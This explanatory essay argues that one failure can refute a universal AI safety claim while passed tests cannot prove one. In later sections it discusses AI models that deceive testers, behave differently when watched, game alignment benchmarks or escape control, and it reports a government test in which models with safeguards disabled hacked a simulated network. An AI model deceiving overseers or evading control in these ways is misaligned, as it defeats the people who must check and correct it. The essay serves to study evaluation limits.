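# Why one failure can refute a claim of AI safety and passed tests cannot prove it

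## Why can one failure refute a claim that no number of passed tests proves?

The testing asymmetry is the fact that one failure refutes a claim about every case, while a finite number of passed tests does not prove it. For example, the claim "The system behaves safely on all inputs" covers more cases than anyone can try. Philosophers of science worked out the logic while discussing laws of nature, and computer scientists applied it to programs in the late 1960s. The asymmetry matters for current AI because developers rely heavily on testing. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, produces its replies from billions of numerical settings adjusted during training, and no one can yet tell from those settings how the model will behave in every situation.

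Alignment is the effort to make an AI system act on the aims and within the limits that its designers or users intend. An evaluation is a planned test of a model's behaviour or abilities, with a rule for scoring the result. The International AI Safety Report 2026 recommends "capability evaluations to assess potentially dangerous behaviours", according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and search for inputs that make a system misbehave.

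### The claim, its negation and the two inferences

Write S(x) for "the system behaves safely on input x". "Input" has to be read broadly here. It includes the whole conversation so far, any documents or tools the system has to hand, and, since language models usually pick their words partly at random, the random draw as well. The safety claim is then

∀x S(x): for all inputs x, the system is safe on x.

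This is a universal claim, a claim about every member of a class. Its negation is an existential claim, a claim that at least one case exists:

∃x ¬S(x): for some input x, the system is not safe on x.

The claim that a system behaves safely on every input is false if the system misbehaves on even one input; it doesn't have to misbehave on all of them. A model that refuses a dangerous request in 999,999 phrasings and complies with the millionth makes the claim false, even though the model is safe in nearly every case.

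One failure refutes the universal claim by *modus tollens*, the rule of logic that lets us infer "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B". Let *a* be an input on which a tester has seen the system misbehave.

1. If the system is safe on every input, it is safe on *a*.
2. It is not safe on *a*.
3. Therefore it is not safe on every input.

Anyone who accepts the two premises has to accept the conclusion, however odd the input was and however many others the system handled well. An input that makes a universal claim false is called a counterexample.

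Suppose a tester tries n inputs, a₁ to aₙ, and the system is safe on all of them. An argument is valid only if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. But a system could be safe on every input except some untested input *b*. It would pass all n tests, and the universal claim would still be false. A programmer could build such a system in a few lines of code, with a rule that fires only when the input contains a secret password. The same construction works however large n is, as long as some input remains untested.

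The passed tests prove the claim only with the further premise that a₁ to aₙ are all the possible inputs. Without that premise, the tester is reasoning "a safe system would pass; this system passed; therefore it is safe". Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent, and *Confirmation and Refutation of Theories*, an introduction to the philosopher Karl Popper, lists it as invalid in a table that also includes the valid form *modus tollens*.

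### Popper's use of the asymmetry

Popper built an account of science on this difference. *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934 in German, 1959 in English), starts from the problem of induction, which asks what justifies inferring a general law from particular observations. Popper argued that however many white swans people have seen, the sightings do not justify the conclusion that all swans are white. Universal statements, he wrote, "are never derivable from singular statements, but can be contradicted by singular statements".

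From this Popper drew a criterion for telling empirical science from everything else. Experience must be able to refute a scientific theory, but need not be able to prove it. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" fails the criterion because no weather could refute it, while "it will rain here tomorrow" meets it. He added that a statement conveys more about the world the more it rules out. By that standard, "safe on all inputs" conveys a lot because it rules out unsafe behavior on every input, provided that someone fixes in advance what counts as unsafe. If a developer reclassifies each failure as harmless afterward, no test can refute the claim.

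Popper called a theory that has survived severe tests "corroborated". The word describes how the theory has done in past tests; it does not mean that the theory is true or even probable. In a later chapter of the same book, he called the whole problem of the probability of hypotheses "misconceived" and proposed asking instead which trials a hypothesis has withstood.

Popper's reason was that trying to justify induction from experience leads to an infinite regress. To infer laws from observations, a scientist needs a principle of induction, a rule that such inferences are sound. That principle is itself a universal statement, so justifying it from experience means inferring a general rule from particular cases again. That inference needs a second principle to justify it, the second needs a third, and so on. Popper argued that claiming only that a law is probable does not help, because the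 rule that past success makes future success probable also needs to be justified.

Popper's thesis that passed tests do not even raise the probability of a universal claim is far stronger than the testing asymmetry. It is contested in the philosophy of science, and Bayesian statisticians reject it. No one disputes that passing any number of tests does not entail a universal claim, since this is elementary logic. An argument that testing cannot prove a system safe needs only this logical point.

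Popper was also more careful about refutation than his popular reputation suggests. He granted that a defender can always rescue a theory from a bad result by adding an assumption or changing a definition. The physicist Pierre Duhem had stressed this weakness of refutation before him. In response, Popper proposed a rule that scientists should not rescue their theories in this way.

### Dijkstra's multiplier

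No one can list all swans, because the list would have to include future ones. A digital circuit with a fixed word length, however, has a finite list of inputs, so a tester who tried every input would prove a claim about all of them. Such a proof is logically possible, and in 1969 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra worked out the practical obstacle to it.

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) discusses a machine at Dijkstra's own university in Eindhoven that, according to its documentation, contained a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. The naive way to check whether the circuit is correct is to try every multiplication. A 27-bit integer can take 2^27 values, about 134 million, so there are 2^54 possible pairs, or roughly 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. In a lecture,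 *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra put the speed at 2^14 multiplications a second and arrived at 30,000 years.

Dijkstra agreed that the machine would carry out only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its whole working life. But no one knows beforehand which ones, so the circuit has to be correct for all of them. A programmer writes "the product" of two quantities and relies on the result whatever their values turn out to be, which is legitimate only if the circuit would multiply any pair correctly. An AI developer who releases a model to the public is in much the same position, because no one knows beforehand which prompts it will receive.

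So the tester tries only a sample of the multiplications, and Dijkstra points out that the sample may miss whole classes of them that are "in some sense 'critical'". Suppose the circuit fails whenever either factor is the most negative number it can represent. About 268 million pairs would then be faulty, which is one in every 67 million possible pairs. A tester who draws a million pairs at random has about a 98.5 per cent chance of seeing no failure. An engineer who knows how the circuit represents negative numbers would test the most negative one early.

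Dijkstra's argument applies as long as the mechanism is treated as a black box, which means that the tester judges it only by its inputs and outputs. He concluded that it is impossible to convincingly demonstrate the correctness of a black box, and that "our only hope lies in *not* regarding the mechanism as a black box". His own approach was to write programs whose structure allows a proof of correctness.

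The section ends with its best-known sentence, which Dijkstra labelled a corollary of what came before: programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" The notes are dated August 1969, and the printed second edition is from April 1970. Between those dates, at a NATO conference near Rome in the last week of October 1969, Dijkstra put it more briefly: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Buxton and Randell (1970) printed the exchange in *Software Engineering Techniques*. The American computer scientist Alan Perlis had just taken the opposite view, that a few well-chosen test cases can be enough. Dijkstra did not object to testing as a way to find faults, and the version in *On the reliability of programs* says that testing works "very effectively" for showing that bugs are present.

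Dijkstra concluded that testing can never show the absence of bugs in mechanisms that are both too large to test exhaustively and closed to inspection. People who quote his sentence alone usually drop that condition, and without it the sentence is false. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes the simplest correction: if a function has finitely many inputs, trying them all does show the absence of bugs.

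Two further remarks from the same period explain why Dijkstra would not settle for "probably fine". The first was his own: if each of a large program's N parts is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. Dijkstra gave only the formula, but if p is 99.9 per cent, a program with a thousand parts has about a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and one with ten thousand parts has a chance of less than one in 20,000. The formula treats faults in different parts as independent, which is only a rough assumption. The second remark came from a participant named Reynolds at the Rome conference, who said in the discussion recorded by Buxton and Randell that obscure bugs are awkward because they become more likely to appear with time and wider use. Once millions of people use a program, somebody will almost certainly meet a fault that a single user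 would never meet.

### The same sum on today's hardware

Dijkstra's figure of 10,000 years is out of date. At a billion checks a second, 2^54 multiplications take about 208 days, and a thousand such machines working in parallel would finish in five hours. Exhaustive testing of the circuit in Eindhoven is now feasible, and it would count as a proof, provided the equipment recording the results works.

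The argument still holds because the number of possible inputs has grown too. Each bit added to the word length quadruples the number of pairs, and ordinary processors now multiply 64-bit integers. A language model has far more possible inputs. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a prompt of exactly 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, there are 100,000^100 = 10^500 possible prompts.

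| What to test | Number of inputs | Time at a billion checks a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27-bit multiplier | 2^54, about 1.8 × 10^16 | about 7 months |
| 64-bit multiplier | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |
| 100-token prompts, vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^500 | about 3 × 10^483 years |

Faster hardware would not make it practical to check every case in the lower two rows. A billion machines, each running a billion checks a second, would still need about 10^13 years for the 64-bit multiplier, several hundred times the age of the universe. For the prompts, the same machines would shorten the time from about 10^483 years to about 10^474.

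Most of those 10^500 strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^400 made sense, 10^100 sensible prompts would remain, far too many to test. A claim about all inputs also includes the gibberish, and a model could respond to it harmfully. Prompts can also run to many thousands of tokens, so 10^500 is a very low estimate.

Counting inputs also understates the difficulty of testing language models, because evaluators can't assume, as Dijkstra could, that each test will be scored correctly. A multiplication has one right answer, which a second circuit can supply in a nanosecond. But whether a reply to a medical question is safe may depend on who is asking and what they do next, and a human judge can get it wrong.

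### Long runs of passes in mathematics

Number theory provides unusually clear evidence about how much a very long run of passed tests should persuade us. Each check has an exact answer, the runs are enormous, and in several cases a proof later established whether the run was misleading.

In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya studied how many prime factors whole numbers have, counting repeats, so that 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three. Each number scores +1 if its count is even and −1 if it is odd, and L(n) is the total of the scores from 1 to n. L(8) is −2, because five of the first eight numbers (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) have an odd count and three (1, 4 and 6) have an even one. Pólya asked whether L(n) is zero or less for every n from 2 onward. He did not conjecture that it is, as *Oscillation results for the summatory functions of fake mu's* (2024) points out, although most writers call it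 Pólya's conjecture.

Pólya checked the numbers up to 1,500, and by 1956 the mathematician D. H. Lehmer had checked up to 600,000 without finding an exception. Brent and van de Lune (2011) describe what followed in *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function*. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that exceptions exist, without producing one. His calculation pointed to numbers near 1.8 × 10^361, which no one could ever reach by counting. Two years later Sherman Lehman found a much smaller exception, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka identified the smallest, 906,150,257, where the running total reaches +1. That is about 1,500 times the largest number Lehmer had checked.

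Testing numbers at random would have worked little better than testing them in order. The first exceptions all lie in one stretch of fewer than 340,000 numbers just above 906 million, and a later search found no others up to 250 billion. A random draw from the numbers up to 250 billion would land in that stretch about once in 740,000 tries.

Yet experts had reason from the problem's structure to doubt that the answer to Pólya's question was "yes", even while every number anyone had checked still passed. In 1942, A. E. Ingham showed that a "yes" would require exact numerical relations among quantities that nobody had reason to think were related. Brent and van de Lune write that after Ingham's work Haselgrove's result was "no surprise".

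Platt and Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10^12*, mention a more extreme case. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and li(x) a standard formula that approximates it. For every x from 2 to 10^19, li(x) is larger than π(x). Someone who tested the claim "π(x) is always less than li(x)" on each whole number in that range would see it pass about ten quintillion times. But J. E. Littlewood had already proved the claim false in 1914, by showing that π(x) rises above li(x) and falls below it again infinitely often.

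By contrast, no check has found a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which that function equals zero. Apart from those at the negative even numbers, all the zeros lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero in the strip lies exactly on its centre line. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey, lists checks that grew from 15 zeros in 1903 to 25,000 in 1956 and 1.5 billion in 1986. Platt and Trudgian later confirmed the conjecture for the lowest 12,363,153,437,138 zeros, using 7.5 million core hours of computing.

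Their method did rigorously prove a universal claim, that every zero in the strip up to a height of about three trillion lies on the centre line. The program follows that line and counts how often a version of the zeta function changes sign; each change marks a zero on the line. A separate calculation, which goes back to Alan Turing, gives the total number of zeros in the strip up to the same height. If the two counts agree, all of those zeros are on the line. The result proves nothing about the next zero above that height, so Platt and Trudgian spoke of "partial verifications" in the absence of a proof.

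The survey rated these computations "overwhelming evidence" for the Riemann hypothesis, which turned out to be true. But the false statement about primes had passed ten quintillion tests and the Riemann hypothesis only twelve trillion, so a reader judging by the counts alone would have chosen the false one.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its size as 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement expresses Riemann's conjecture, that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves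 is that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one of those checkers took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to check the entire exported proof, not counting the time to compile it or discover it. The checker confirmed that each step follows from earlier steps and from Lean's standard axioms. It did this without examining any zeros, yet the theorem covers all of the infinitely many zeros.

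## Which claims about an AI system can a test refute, and which can it prove?

The testing asymmetry applies to universal claims such as "safe on every input". Other claims concern what a model can do, what it will eventually do, how often it fails, and whether it acts the same when nobody is watching. Whether a test can prove or refute a claim depends on the claim's logical form. For some claims, one test can provide proof, but no number of tests can refute them.

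### What a model can and cannot do

"The model can break into a company network" is an existential claim. It means that the model breaks in on at least one run, with at least one combination of prompt, tools, computing budget and further training. One genuine success proves it, but a failed attempt does not refute it, because a different prompt or a longer run might have worked. "The model cannot break in" is the opposite, a universal claim that the model fails on every run with every such combination, so one success refutes it and failed attempts do not prove it.

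A single test can therefore prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. Developers nonetheless rely on claims that a model lacks such abilities. Google DeepMind, for example, has based a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) on the claim that a model lacks the abilities it would need for scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers do not share.

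In late 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, obtained results of both kinds from one test. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack on its own from start to finish. The institute had planted a weak route in earlier ranges for models to find, but it planted none in the new one, Zero Energy. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim was to find out whether models can discover and exploit an attack path by themselves. The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research and followed many standard defensive practices.

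*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports how three OpenAI models did on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and the models had no internet access. The institute had also misconfigured the range, so the models started with more access to internal systems than intended. They had no login credentials, but they were roughly in the position of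 an attacker who already has a foothold inside the network.

The successes prove that GPT-6.2 Astra can compromise this network from that starting position under those conditions. They also prove every weaker existential claim, such as "under some conditions, the model can compromise a network with no planted weakness". They do not prove that the model could have got in from outside or that it could evade a security team. They also do not prove that a member of the public could get the released version to do the same, since that version has its safeguards on. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

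Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that the model always succeeds, because that claim is universal and also covers runs that were not tested. A model that succeeds four times in five would succeed in twelve independent runs in a row about 7 per cent of the time.

Sol's failures support much less, because Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, as the institute noted. The other two models' results show how much a time limit can matter. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median solve took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. If the institute had stopped every run after ten hours, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have counted as failures. With a five-hour limit, all twelve would have failed, since the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and an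 evaluator who saw only those failures might have concluded that the model lacked the ability. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and the results of any capability test should be read the same way.

Developers' documents contain both forms of claim, sometimes side by side. In the system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the models' tests and risks, OpenAI wrote that in testing the models "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Despite the word "unable", this is a record of failed attempts. OpenAI also wrote that the models do not reach "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework, which is an inability claim that goes well beyond that record.

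The Critical threshold consists of two "can" claims, and a model reaches it by meeting either one. The first is that the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote of Astra, then unreleased, that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Ruling it out would have required OpenAI to establish a universal claim, whereas a clear enough success would establish that the model does reach the level. According to Thesis9, the AI Security Institute thinks that Zero Energy supplied evidence for the second ability. The setup error leaves some room for dispute, because an attack from start to finish normally includes gaining the first foothold.

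### "Never" and "eventually"

Computer scientists have a more exact theory of which claims an observed run can refute. A run, or trace, is the sequence of states a system passes through, and in the theory it may be infinite. A safety property, in their sense, requires that some specified bad thing never happens. Lamport explains in *Session 9 Liveness* that if a run violates a safety property, an observer can tell from a finite portion of the run, even if the run is infinite. For example, "The agent never sends a file outside the company" is a safety property, and once the agent has sent one, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

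This technical sense is narrower than "safety" in "AI safety", and a useless system can have a safety property. Leslie Lamport, the computer scientist who first defined the term, gives the example of mutual exclusion, which requires that no two processes be in a critical section of code at the same time. An algorithm that never lets any process in satisfies this rule. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every request never gives dangerous instructions.

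A designer also needs liveness properties to exclude such systems. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the agent eventually stops whenever a user tells it to. No finite run can refute this claim, because however long a tester waits after giving the order, the agent might still stop later. A finite run can't prove it either, because the claim covers future orders as well as those the tester has seen the agent obey.

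A tester can make the claim "the agent eventually stops when told to" refutable by adding a deadline. "The agent stops within ten seconds of being told to" is a safety property, so one timed run can refute it. The new claim is also stronger, since an agent that always takes a minute to stop satisfies the old claim but violates the new one. For a shutdown order, the user probably wanted a deadline all along.

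Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the first formal definition of a liveness property, which is one that every finite run can be continued to satisfy. They also proved that any property of individual runs combines a safety property and a liveness property. The claim "after an order to stop, the agent deletes nothing more and eventually stops" has both parts. A run in which the agent deletes a file after the order refutes the claim by violating the safety part. Delay alone can't refute the claim, because the agent could still stop later.

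Engineers prove safety and liveness properties using knowledge of how the system works inside, not by running it. To prove a safety property, they look for an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For a liveness property, they look for a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of tasks left in a queue.

### Claims that compare one run with another

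Some important claims are about how a model's behavior compares across situations, not about individual runs. One example is "the model behaves the same whether or not it is observed". Suppose a model declines to copy a confidential file during a test. Nothing is wrong with that run, but whether it counts against the claim depends on what the model would have done with the same file and no sign of a test.

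Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave a general theory of such claims in *Hyperproperties*. They model a system as the set T of all its possible runs. An ordinary property P is the set of acceptable runs, and the system has the property if all its runs are acceptable (T ⊆ P). A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable sets of runs, and the system has it if T as a whole is one of those sets (T ∈ H).

In computer security, noninterference requires that commands from users with a high security clearance have no effect on anything that users with a low clearance can see. If a low-clearance clerk's screen freezes for two seconds, that run alone does not reveal a violation. The system leaks information if the screen would not have frozen without the secret commands, and a tester needs a second run without those commands to establish this. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025)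 adds robustness to the requirements that nobody can judge from single executions. For example, refuting the claim that small changes to a prompt make only small changes to the answer takes two prompts and their answers.

Two runs can refute the claim that a deterministic model behaves the same whether or not it is observed. The tester gives the model the same task with and without signs of a test, and the claim is false if the behaviour differs. A chatbot's replies are partly random, however, so two runs may differ even when the prompts are identical. A sensible version of the claim would therefore be that the model is equally likely to misbehave in both conditions, which the tester has to check by comparing rates over many runs. The tester also records every run, so the model is observed in both conditions. Only the signs of a test can vary, and the comparison works only if the model takes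 the runs without them for real use.

Removing some of a system's possible behaviours can falsify a hyperproperty, which is a claim that compares runs. It cannot falsify a true claim that the system never does Y, because every run that remains was already acceptable. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on it. If the system is restricted to outputting the secret bit, it does nothing that it could not do before, yet every output reveals the secret. Similarly, a developer might take a model that behaves the same everywhere and train it to drop certain harmful replies, using only conversations that look like tests. If the training carries over only to similar conversations, the model produces fewer harmful replies than before, but the claim that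 it behaves the same whether or not it is observed becomes false.

### Claims that mix "every" and "some"

"For every request there is some safe answer that the model will give" begins like a universal claim and contains an existential one. With r for a request and a for an answer, it is

∀r ∃a (a is safe, and the model gives a in reply to r on at least one run).

A single test result can neither prove nor refute the claim that, for every request, a model can give at least one safe answer. One safe answer proves this for only one request. One unsafe answer does not refute it, because the model might answer the same request safely on another run. To refute it, a tester would have to find a request to which every answer the model might give is unsafe, and that is a universal claim about the model's answers. The exception is a model that always gives the same answer to the same request, since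 one unsafe answer then shows that the request has no safe one.

The claim is also much weaker than it sounds, because it is true even of a model that answers every request dangerously 999 times in 1,000. Anyone who wants assurance needs the stronger claim that every answer to every request is safe, which one unsafe answer refutes.

The order of "every" and "there is" in a claim also matters. A developer that fixes each jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) soon after someone reports it may be right that for every jailbreak there is a fix that stops it. It does not follow that there is one fix that stops every jailbreak. Even if the first claim is true, attackers could keep succeeding indefinitely by using new prompts that the developer has not yet blocked.

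### Claims about how often a model fails

Developers who accept that their model will sometimes fail may claim that it fails less than once in a million uses. One failure does not refute this claim. If the true rate is one in two million, the claim is true, but there is about a 39 per cent chance of at least one failure in the first million uses.

More failures make the claim hard to believe but don't strictly contradict it. Suppose the model fails three times in its first 1,000 uses. If the uses are independent and the true failure rate is below one in a million, the chance of three or more failures is less than one in six billion. Passes don't prove the claim either. A model that fails once in 500,000 uses, twice the claimed limit, still has about a 14 per cent chance of completing a million uses without a failure. Statisticians can use a record of passes to set an upper bound on the failure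 rate at a stated level of confidence, which is useful but weaker than proof.

Clarkson and Schneider make the same distinction for a service's response time. A single execution that averages 1 second or more refutes the claim that "the mean response time in each execution is less than 1 second." The claim that "the mean response time over all executions is less than 1 second" can still be true if such executions are rare. Like a claim about a failure rate, this second claim is about the whole set of executions.

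In the table below, "every case" covers whatever the claim ranges over, including prompts, tools, further training and random choices.

| Claim | Form | What refutes it | What proves it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model can do X | Existential | Failure in every case | One success |
| The model cannot do X | Universal | One success | Failure in every case |
| The agent never does Y | Universal (safety property) | One finite run in which it does Y | Every case, or a proof from its structure |
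| The agent always stops eventually | Universal (liveness property) | No finite run | A proof from its structure |
| The model behaves the same whether or not it is observed | Hyperproperty | Two differing runs, if the model is deterministic | A comparison of every such pair |
| For every request there is some safe answer it will give | Mixed | A request with no safe answer | A safe answer to every request |
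| The model fails less than once in a million uses | Probabilistic | Strictly, no finite number of failures | Strictly, no finite number of passes |

### Claims too vague to test

All the claims in the table are definite enough for someone to work out what would count against them, but many public statements about AI safety are not. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that the model goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did in agentic coding tasks, where a model carries out programming work by itself, "though absolute rates remain low". Data could contradict the comparison with GPT-5.5, but they couldn't contradict the claim that rates are "low" until someone defines "low" with a number.

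In September 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents involving them, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was too early for outside bodies to verify companies' safety commitments and audit their safety cases. Several AI systems had recently acted against their developers' intentions, and people in the industry were discussing the idea. Cotra wrote that companies' claims about the risk of humans losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

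Cotra proposes producing far more concrete evidence before trying to verify anything. Outside investigators would form specific, testable hypotheses about the risk and look for many different ways to test them. They would also publish as much of the underlying evidence as they could, so that other scientists could draw their own conclusions and judge the quality of the investigation. She concedes that they couldn't publish everything, because companies need to protect trade secrets. In METR's own report on an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, the investigators described their methods but did not publish their prompts or code.

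Her criticism fits claims about loss of control better than claims about dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking uses loose words such as "many" and "hardened", but it was clear enough for the AI Security Institute to build a network and get a relevant result. Nobody has specified as clearly what behavior would show that a model might try to escape human control, or what evidence would show that it would not.

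## How is the point used in arguments about AI alignment?

People who doubt that testing can show an AI system to be safe usually combine the testing asymmetry with predictions about what future systems will be able to do and what a failure would cost. Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI system must behave safely in all, or nearly all, of the situations it will meet.
2. Testers can try only finitely many situations, and passing those does not entail safety in the rest.
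3. The situations that matter most will differ from the tested ones, because by then the system will be more capable or have more power.
4. The first serious failure may be impossible to repair.

They conclude that a clean test record is not a good enough reason to trust a very capable AI system with power.

The asymmetry between refuting and proving a safety claim supports only one premise of the argument, that finitely many passed tests cannot prove an AI safe. How much safety to demand is a judgement about acceptable risk. The argument also needs separate evidence about whether tests resemble the situations that matter and whether people could recover from a failure, because both depend on how AI develops.

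The best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2025 he and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*.

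### Failures that random tests never hit

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, Yudkowsky imagines a system that takes in one kilobyte of input per session, which allows about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make the system do something its designer did not intend, a random input has about a one in 10^2,300 chance of being one of them. A computer trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the system might.

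This system would pass every random test anyone could run, yet it is not safe on every input. If the inputs in real use were also random, the flaw would never matter in practice. It matters because somebody is looking for it. Yudkowsky adds that this doesn't require an enemy, since any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined. An AI system searching for the most effective way to reach a goal could be such a process.

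Yudkowsky's remedy is to rely on fewer assumptions. A programmer who hides a file of passwords has to assume that nobody will manage to read it. Storing only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check but not unscramble, is better because a thief who reads the file still can't log in. He wants AI developers to take the same approach, for example by building a system to suspend itself after a set amount of self-improvement until a programmer approves, rather than betting on how fast it can improve.

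The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that proofs, like tests, cannot guarantee that an AI is safe. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects statements that verification has limits for mathematical proofs, software and intelligent agents, and that even "provable safety" is not a 100 per cent guarantee. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds a theorem that no fixed formal verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity. However, if even mathematical proofs fall short of certainty, a lack of certainty does not show that AI is especially dangerous. It is a reason for alarm only if people need certainty about AI, or something close to it.

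The asymmetry also works against people who say that safe AI is impossible. Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* includes the remark that "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier". It is aimed at the claim that no friendly AI can exist, which covers every possible design, so one safe design would refute it. But testing alone could not identify that design, because "this design is safe on every input" is also a universal claim.

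### How much safety is enough?

Engineers and regulators normally ask whether a risk is acceptable rather than whether it is zero. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which he first posted in 2022, Yudkowsky likewise writes that he is not demanding provable alignment or certainty. He would accept a powerful AI system that did some enormously useful task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He argues that developers are not on course to achieve even that.

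So the argument doesn't need safety in all situations, and safety in nearly all of them can still be very demanding when a system acts often. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, calculates that an AI system making 1,000 decisions a second with an error rate of one in a billion would fail every 11.6 days, or about 31 times a year. Yao implausibly treats every error as a catastrophe. But suppose some errors are irreparable, and people want the chance of an irreparable error in a year to be below 1 per cent. If each decision carried the same risk, the rate of such errors would have to be below about one in three trillion decisions.

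Most decisions give a system no opportunity to do irreparable harm. If it had only 100 such opportunities in a year, a failure rate of one in 10,000 on those occasions would meet the same target. That rate sounds far more achievable, but testers would need to know how the system behaves on those 100 occasions, and they might learn very little about that from its good conduct in the other 31 billion decisions.

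### Testing only what is safe to test

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that developers can't train a system by letting it try to kill its operators and then correcting it. They have to train and test it while it is too weak to kill them, and hope that its good behaviour carries over to conditions in which it could. He expects some problems to appear only in highly capable systems. His main example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. They can't detect the deception from its outputs, because the system chooses those outputs to hide it.

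Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the gap between a test and the real situation in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book. In their example, you are considering making your colleague Bob dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. Bob's good behaviour there is weak evidence of how he would rule the country, because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the real job.

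Testers could try to trick an AI system into believing that it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system fooled by this trick is less capable than the one that matters, and that being told you have a weapon differs from having built one and understanding it in detail. They accept that a good enough theory of how AI systems think could connect the test to the real situation, but the theory itself would be untested in the real situation. Newton's mechanics makes accurate predictions in a huge range of cases but fails near the speed of light. Before physicists found that out, their only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury.

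Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contrasts testing AI with crash-testing cars. A test crash gives a fairly good idea of what happens in a real crash. But suppose an AI developer changes how it trains a model and then sees fewer deceptive incidents. The model may have become less deceptive, better at deceiving people, or better at judging when they would catch it. Karnofsky compares this problem to that of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean for years because he hid his doping so well. A model could also be sincerely well behaved while people are in charge and act differently once it has power over them. Karnofsky compares this to King Lear, who learned what two of his daughters were like only after giving them his kingdom.

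These are reasons to expect that tests could mislead, not measurements of how often they do. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that developers can close the gap gradually. People would align AI systems about as capable as human researchers, rather than a superintelligence, and those systems would build and check slightly more capable successors. For example, systems that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that take a person 12 months could train systems for 24-month tasks. They could combine many 12-month efforts to grade one longer piece of work, and score the new system's forecasts of past events whose outcomes it doesn't know.

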